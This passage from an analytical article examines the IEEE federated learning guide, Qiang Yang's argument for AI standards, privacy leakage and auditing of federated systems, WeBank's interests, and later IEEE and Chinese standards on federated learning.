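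The finished model needs its own assessment because attackers may be able to extract personal data from it or find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference). Encrypting the updates during training does not remove these risks.

According to the EDPS paper, federated learning reduces data sharing and makes a single breach very unlikely to expose all the training data. But even local training on personal data needs a legal basis. The paper, which does not state an official EDPS position, recommends secure aggregation, protected hardware and added noise, among other safeguards, and notes that none is sufficient alone. Similarly, the British Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to combine federated learning with other privacy technologies if their risk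 assessment finds that updates could identify people.

### What the privacy measures can establish

The guide's measures of leakage can show how much a particular attack recovers from a particular system. If a tester attacks updates computed from 1,000 records and reconstructs five of those records, the extent of leakage is at least 0.5%. The tester can repeat the attack with encryption or noise added and see whether the figure falls. The measures are useful for comparing systems and finding serious faults, such as updates that come from a single record.

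Such a test cannot show that a stronger attack would also fail. The result depends on the attacker's knowledge, the number of records in each update and the stage of training, so a leakage figure means little without those details. Zhang and Mao do not say whether the guide requires testers to report them. IEEE (2023) later published a separate recommended practice for evaluating privacy and security risks.

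A limit that holds against every attack requires a mathematical proof. Differential privacy, the formal basis for many methods that add noise, provides one. For any possible result of the training, it requires that

P(result with a person's record) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it)

and the same with the two sides exchanged. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If ε is 5, the factor can be as high as 148, which promises very little. Because the limit applies to whatever the system releases, it can cover the finished model as well as the updates. Zhang and Mao do not say whether the guide wants a proof of this kind or an estimate from test attacks.

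No measure could show that a useful system fully achieves the purpose in IEEE's summary. If the retailer receives the joint model's predictions for its customers, it learns something about their likely standing with the bank, even if the training leaks no records. The guide's measures can help limit what the companies learn from each other's records, but the companies still have to decide which predictions each may see.

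## Yang's case for standards in AI governance and how the guide has been used

Yang has argued at length for federated learning but only briefly for standards. His views on standards appear in a talk, an interview and documents he wrote with others, and none of these contains a developed theory of how standards should govern AI.

### Three laws of AI

The main source is Yang's *Three New Laws of AI* (2020), the slides of a talk from July 2020, when he was WeBank's chief AI officer. Yang starts from the laws of robotics by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and proposes three laws for present-day AI:

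1. AI should protect user privacy.
2. AI should be safe, which in the talk means that models should withstand attacks.
3. AI should explain itself to humans.

Unlike Asimov's laws, Yang's have no order of priority, although they can conflict. For example, masking updates protects privacy but makes poisoning harder to trace.

Under the first law, Yang argues that AI gets its strength from big data, but most organisations have little of it. A marketing project at the AI company 4Paradigm had data on more than 100 million small loans but fewer than 100 large ones. Privacy laws are getting stricter, so Yang recommends federated learning as a way to use other organisations' data. He then presents the guide, then still a draft numbered P3652.1. The slide contains a list of the guide's contents and an invitation for more organisations to join the working group, but no explanation of why federated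 learning needs a standard.

The second law covers poisoned training data, inputs altered to fool a trained model, and attacks that extract private data. In one of Yang's examples, an attacker adds altered pictures to the training data, and the model learns to read a stop sign with a small yellow mark as a speed limit sign. He names no standard for this law.

Yang says most about the purpose of a standard under the third law. His example is a bank whose model assesses a loan of 100,000. Developers, regulators and the borrower want to know why the model reached its result, but they need different levels of explanation. Yang presents P2894, an IEEE project for a guide to explainable AI. The guide should give "users, decision makers, regulators and developers evidence about model explainability", help AI comply with regulations and increase public trust in AI products.

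WeBank also led the project to set a standard on explainable AI. IEEE approved the project on 2 June 2020, six weeks after receiving the proposal. According to Cheng's *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* (2020), WeBank organised the first meeting, which 21 companies and institutions joined, including Tencent, Huawei and the retailer JD. Lixin Fan of WeBank became chair, and a data officer from the fund manager China Asset Management became vice-chair.

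### From the laws to a case for standards

The abstract of Yang's later article, *Toward Responsible AI* (2021), presents federated learning as a basis for "privacy-preserving, responsible AI ecosystems" but does not mention standards. It also promises "high security and privacy guarantees", which federated learning does not provide by itself because updates can leak training data.

*What is Federated AI?*, an interview with Yang on the financial news site DigFin, gives a more practical reason for standards. Yang compares sharing data to a joint investment. DigFin then names standards for exchanging data as the first challenge, because Google and WeBank had each designed their own model. It calls for "a SWIFT for messaging around data", after the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, but does not attribute this comparison to Yang.

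Yang, Fan, Tong and Lv wrote the white paper that IEEE published in June 2021, three months after the guide. According to IEEE, the paper gives an overview of federated learning that can serve as a basis for "standards, certifications, laws, policies, and/or product ratings". Its intended readers include lawmakers and corporate policy makers as well as engineers. IEEE (2021) makes a more modest claim for the guide, that it should encourage organisations to use data held in different places while staying within legal and ethical limits.

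These statements fit together into one argument, but Yang makes only part of it:

| Step | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Many organisations have too little data to train good models alone | Yang |
| Privacy laws stop them from simply pooling their data | Yang |
| Federated learning lets them train together without moving raw data | Yang |
| Partners need common standards for exchanging data | DigFin |
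| A standard can give regulators evidence about a system | Yang, about explainability only |
| An account of federated learning can be a basis for certification and law | The white paper |
| The guide's roles and measures let regulators check federated systems | An inference from the steps above |

Yang's argument for standards is most convincing about cooperation. A bank and a retailer that both use "coordinator" in the guide's sense can agree more quickly on who combines the results and who calculates the payments. To carry out checks, regulators also need records to inspect and a rule for what counts as a failure.

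Yang may have said more at an IEEE event on 4 January 2022, where he was scheduled to discuss obstacles to federated learning with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. IEEE's *An Overview of Federated Machine Learning from Industry Experts* announced that the two would consider "where standards could help address them", but does not report their answers.

### What an auditor would need

One objection to this argument is that the guide is voluntary, and a company can say it follows the guide without being tested or certified. The best reply is that shared terms have to come before binding rules. A bank could write the guide's roles and measures into a contract, and a certification body could turn them into requirements.

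A Chinese industry document shows how much work that would take. In its *White Paper on Financial Applications of Federated Learning* (2022), the Beijing FinTech Industry Alliance, whose contributors included WeBank, Ant Group and several large state banks, describes how to audit a federated system:

1. During training, the system keeps evidence of what each participant sent and received, including random numbers, keys and encrypted results. For sensitive data it keeps only a hash, a short code that changes if the data change.
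2. In a dispute, the suspected participant repeats its calculations from its stored records. Alternatively, all the participants repeat the job together.
3. The auditor compares the new results or hashes with the stored ones. If they differ, the participant who carried out that step comes under suspicion.

If the participants cannot carry out the audit themselves, for example because it would expose one party's data, a regulator or another neutral body can do it. The procedure gives the guide's auditor a specific task, but it would not reveal that the retailer had entered false purchases from the start, because repeating the calculation with the same data would produce the same hashes. The alliance lists false data among the attacks on federated learning, because the other parties cannot see what a participant has put in.

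China also has documents that are closer to certification than the guide is. The alliance lists a 2020 specification by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology with requirements and test methods for federated learning products. It lists the specification alongside the guide but does not say that one led to the other. A year after the guide came out, the alliance also wrote that finance still urgently needed its own rules for federated learning and for exchanging data, so it did not think the guide was enough.

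### WeBank's interest

WeBank used and promoted federated learning while Yang, its chief AI officer, was helping to define it. DigFin's *Tencent's WeBank applying "federated learning" in A.I.* reports that the bank had built a credit rating model with the technology. In his 2020 talk, Yang followed an invitation to join the working group with a slide advertising FATE, software that WeBank staff helped to build. IEEE approved the guide two months after the talk, so anyone who accepted the invitation had little time to influence the text.

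WeBank also treats leadership in standards as good publicity. In its press release *Leading Development of New International Standard* (2024), the bank announced that it was leading another IEEE project, on transferring data with blockchains. Yang also had interests outside the bank. IEEE's biography lists him as an independent non-executive director of China Mobile, and the Beijing alliance gives a bank and a telecoms operator as a typical pair for vertical learning. None of this shows that Yang wrote the guide to suit a company, but readers should know about it.

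In WeBank's defence, people who understand a new technique often work for the companies that use it, and IEEE's voting rules limit any one category of interest to a third of the ballot. FATE is open source, so a company can use it without paying WeBank. In their account of the guide, Zhang and Mao mention no requirement to use FATE or any other product.

Competitors can also lead their own standards. TMTPOST, a Chinese technology news site, reports that Ant Group led IEEE 2830, which covers joint machine learning inside protected hardware. This gives companies a choice of documents, but each document can still favor the technique preferred by the company that led it.

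WeBank's interest may have had the most effect on the guide's scope, which follows Yang and colleagues in including vertical learning. This suits a bank that wants other companies' data, but it also has a technical justification, because federated averaging does not work when partners hold different types of data about the same customers. IEEE does not name the other members of the working group, so outsiders cannot check whether WeBank's competitors argued for a different scope.

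### Private but unfair

A system can keep its training data private and still treat people badly. Suppose the bank refuses someone a loan because the retailer returned a low partial score. Because the design keeps the retailer's data private, the bank sees the score but not the purchases behind it. It therefore cannot tell the applicant what to change or easily check whether the purchases are a proxy for the applicant's sex or ethnic origin.

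Chinese legal and standards scholars make the same point more generally. In *Data security and utilization compliance path under the federated learning framework*, Sun (2023) writes that federated learning reduces the risk of breaking data protection law but does not remove a company's duties. Sun argues that attacks and opaque algorithms still make it hard to meet the legal principles of quality, fairness and transparency. In *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, Cheng and Peng (2023) write that trustworthy AI must be explainable, free of discrimination and secure in its handling of data.

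Yang can answer that he never treated privacy as sufficient. His second and third laws cover other requirements, and P2894 was meant to cover one of them. Dividing the work is reasonable, since a single document on everything would be hard to write and harder to use. But fairness is not one of the three laws. It appears in the talk only as one of P2894's aims, and a model's decision can be clearly explained and still be unfair. Separate standards also leave open what a company should do when privacy and explanation conflict, as they do in the loan example.

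### Who has used the guide

Other organisations have used the guide mainly for its vocabulary. In its justification for referring to the guide, ITU listed eleven definitions, from "auditor" to "training", and described them as useful for considering how federated systems work and how to manage them. ITU entered "None" in the form's field for information about the guide's quality. The reference therefore shows that ITU found the terms stable and convenient, but provides little evidence about whether the guide's measures work.

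A 2024 standard from the Shanghai image and graphics society (SIGA), *Guidance for federated learning application of intelligent manufacturing*, takes its definition of federated learning from the guide "with modification". The new wording includes two Chinese slogans, that data are "usable but not visible" and that the model moves while the data stay still. Both ideas are in Yang's 2020 slides, although the first is also common in the Chinese industry.

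The organisations that drafted the Shanghai standard included universities, a car parts maker and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not WeBank, so the definition has spread beyond the company that promoted it. But the standard lists the guide only in its bibliography, and users do not have to consult any other document to apply it.

The Shanghai standard also departs from the guide's structure. It has six roles, including separate ones for the party that supplies the algorithm and the party that does the computing. It recommends detailed logs and audits, but none of the six roles is an auditor. It advises factories to reward participants for their contributions, and to warn or expel those that contribute nothing or slow the system down.

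The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes the guide in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. This is weaker evidence of use, because the entry records no use cases and the catalogue carries a notice that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed its tools.

Researchers cite the guide too, though a citation does not show that they applied it. *Federated Learning for Smart Healthcare* (2021) mentions its evaluation methods and performance metrics but states that there is no universal way to compare systems. *Federated Learning for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) repeats much of that passage in similar words and calls the guide the "latest" standard, although IEEE had already published newer ones. The reference may have passed from one survey to the next without anyone using the guide.

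There is no public sign of a law, audit or contract that relies on the guide, but contracts are usually private, so some companies may use it without saying so. Companies do use federated learning itself. According to the Beijing alliance, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and its fund management subsidiary use a model to predict bond defaults, which they trained by vertical federated learning on the bank's own platform. The alliance's account does not mention the guide.

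### Later IEEE documents

IEEE has continued to work on federated learning, mostly under other leaders. The largest of the newer projects is a security standard that covers several privacy technologies at once. AntTech's *What Does the New IEEE 3169-2025 Standard Mean for Privacy-Preserving Computation Security?*, an article by Ant Group's technology arm, says that Ant led the project and that more than 30 organisations took part. The main documents are:

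| Document | Type | Led by | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 2986-2023 | Recommended practice | Zuping Wu | Malicious and accidental failures, defences, recovery from faults, evaluation of risks |
| IEEE 3187-2024 | Guide | Zuping Wu | Trade-offs between privacy, security, performance and efficiency; supervision over the whole life cycle; explainable results |
| IEEE 3127-2025 | Guide | No chair named in its catalogue entry | Blockchain records that make training easier to audit and trace; permission to use data, which owners can withdraw |
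| IEEE 3169-2025 | Standard | Ant Group | One five-level security scale for federated learning and other privacy technologies |
| P3975 | Standard, in preparation since February 2026 | Jun Li | A reference architecture for industrial equipment |

Two further projects apply federated learning to electricity metering, under Yuan Chi, and to software agents that exchange information, under Zuping Wu.

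The newer documents address many of the gaps raised in the objections to Yang's argument. IEEE 2986 covers attacks, the subject of Yang's second law, and IEEE 3187 covers explanation and conflicts between aims. IEEE 3169 is a standard in the narrow sense, not a guide. The public summaries do not show how far these documents build on the guide, but the entry for IEEE 3127 includes the phrase "data owners, coordinators, model users", three of the guide's four roles.

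The additional documents also bring additional scales. Under IEEE 3169, a level 3 system should resist all known attacks by malicious participants that could do substantial harm. The Beijing alliance's scale also has five levels, but its level 3 covers only participants who follow the procedure while trying to learn what they can. A contract that specifies "level 3" without naming the scale could therefore mean either, and the guide also has its own numbered levels.

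Yang chairs none of the later projects for which IEEE names a chair, but he still directs the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's research institute for federated learning, according to the university's *Professor Yang Qiang Featured in Global Views Monthly Interview* (2026). IEEE lists no active project for his old working group, and it retires documents that go ten years without a revision, so the guide could become inactive around 2030.

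Government policy in China favours more work of this kind. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that China's AI standards committee called a meeting in June 2022 to draft national standards for federated learning. By August 2026 the country had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). It is also seeking a larger international role. China Economic Net reports in *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) that 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026.
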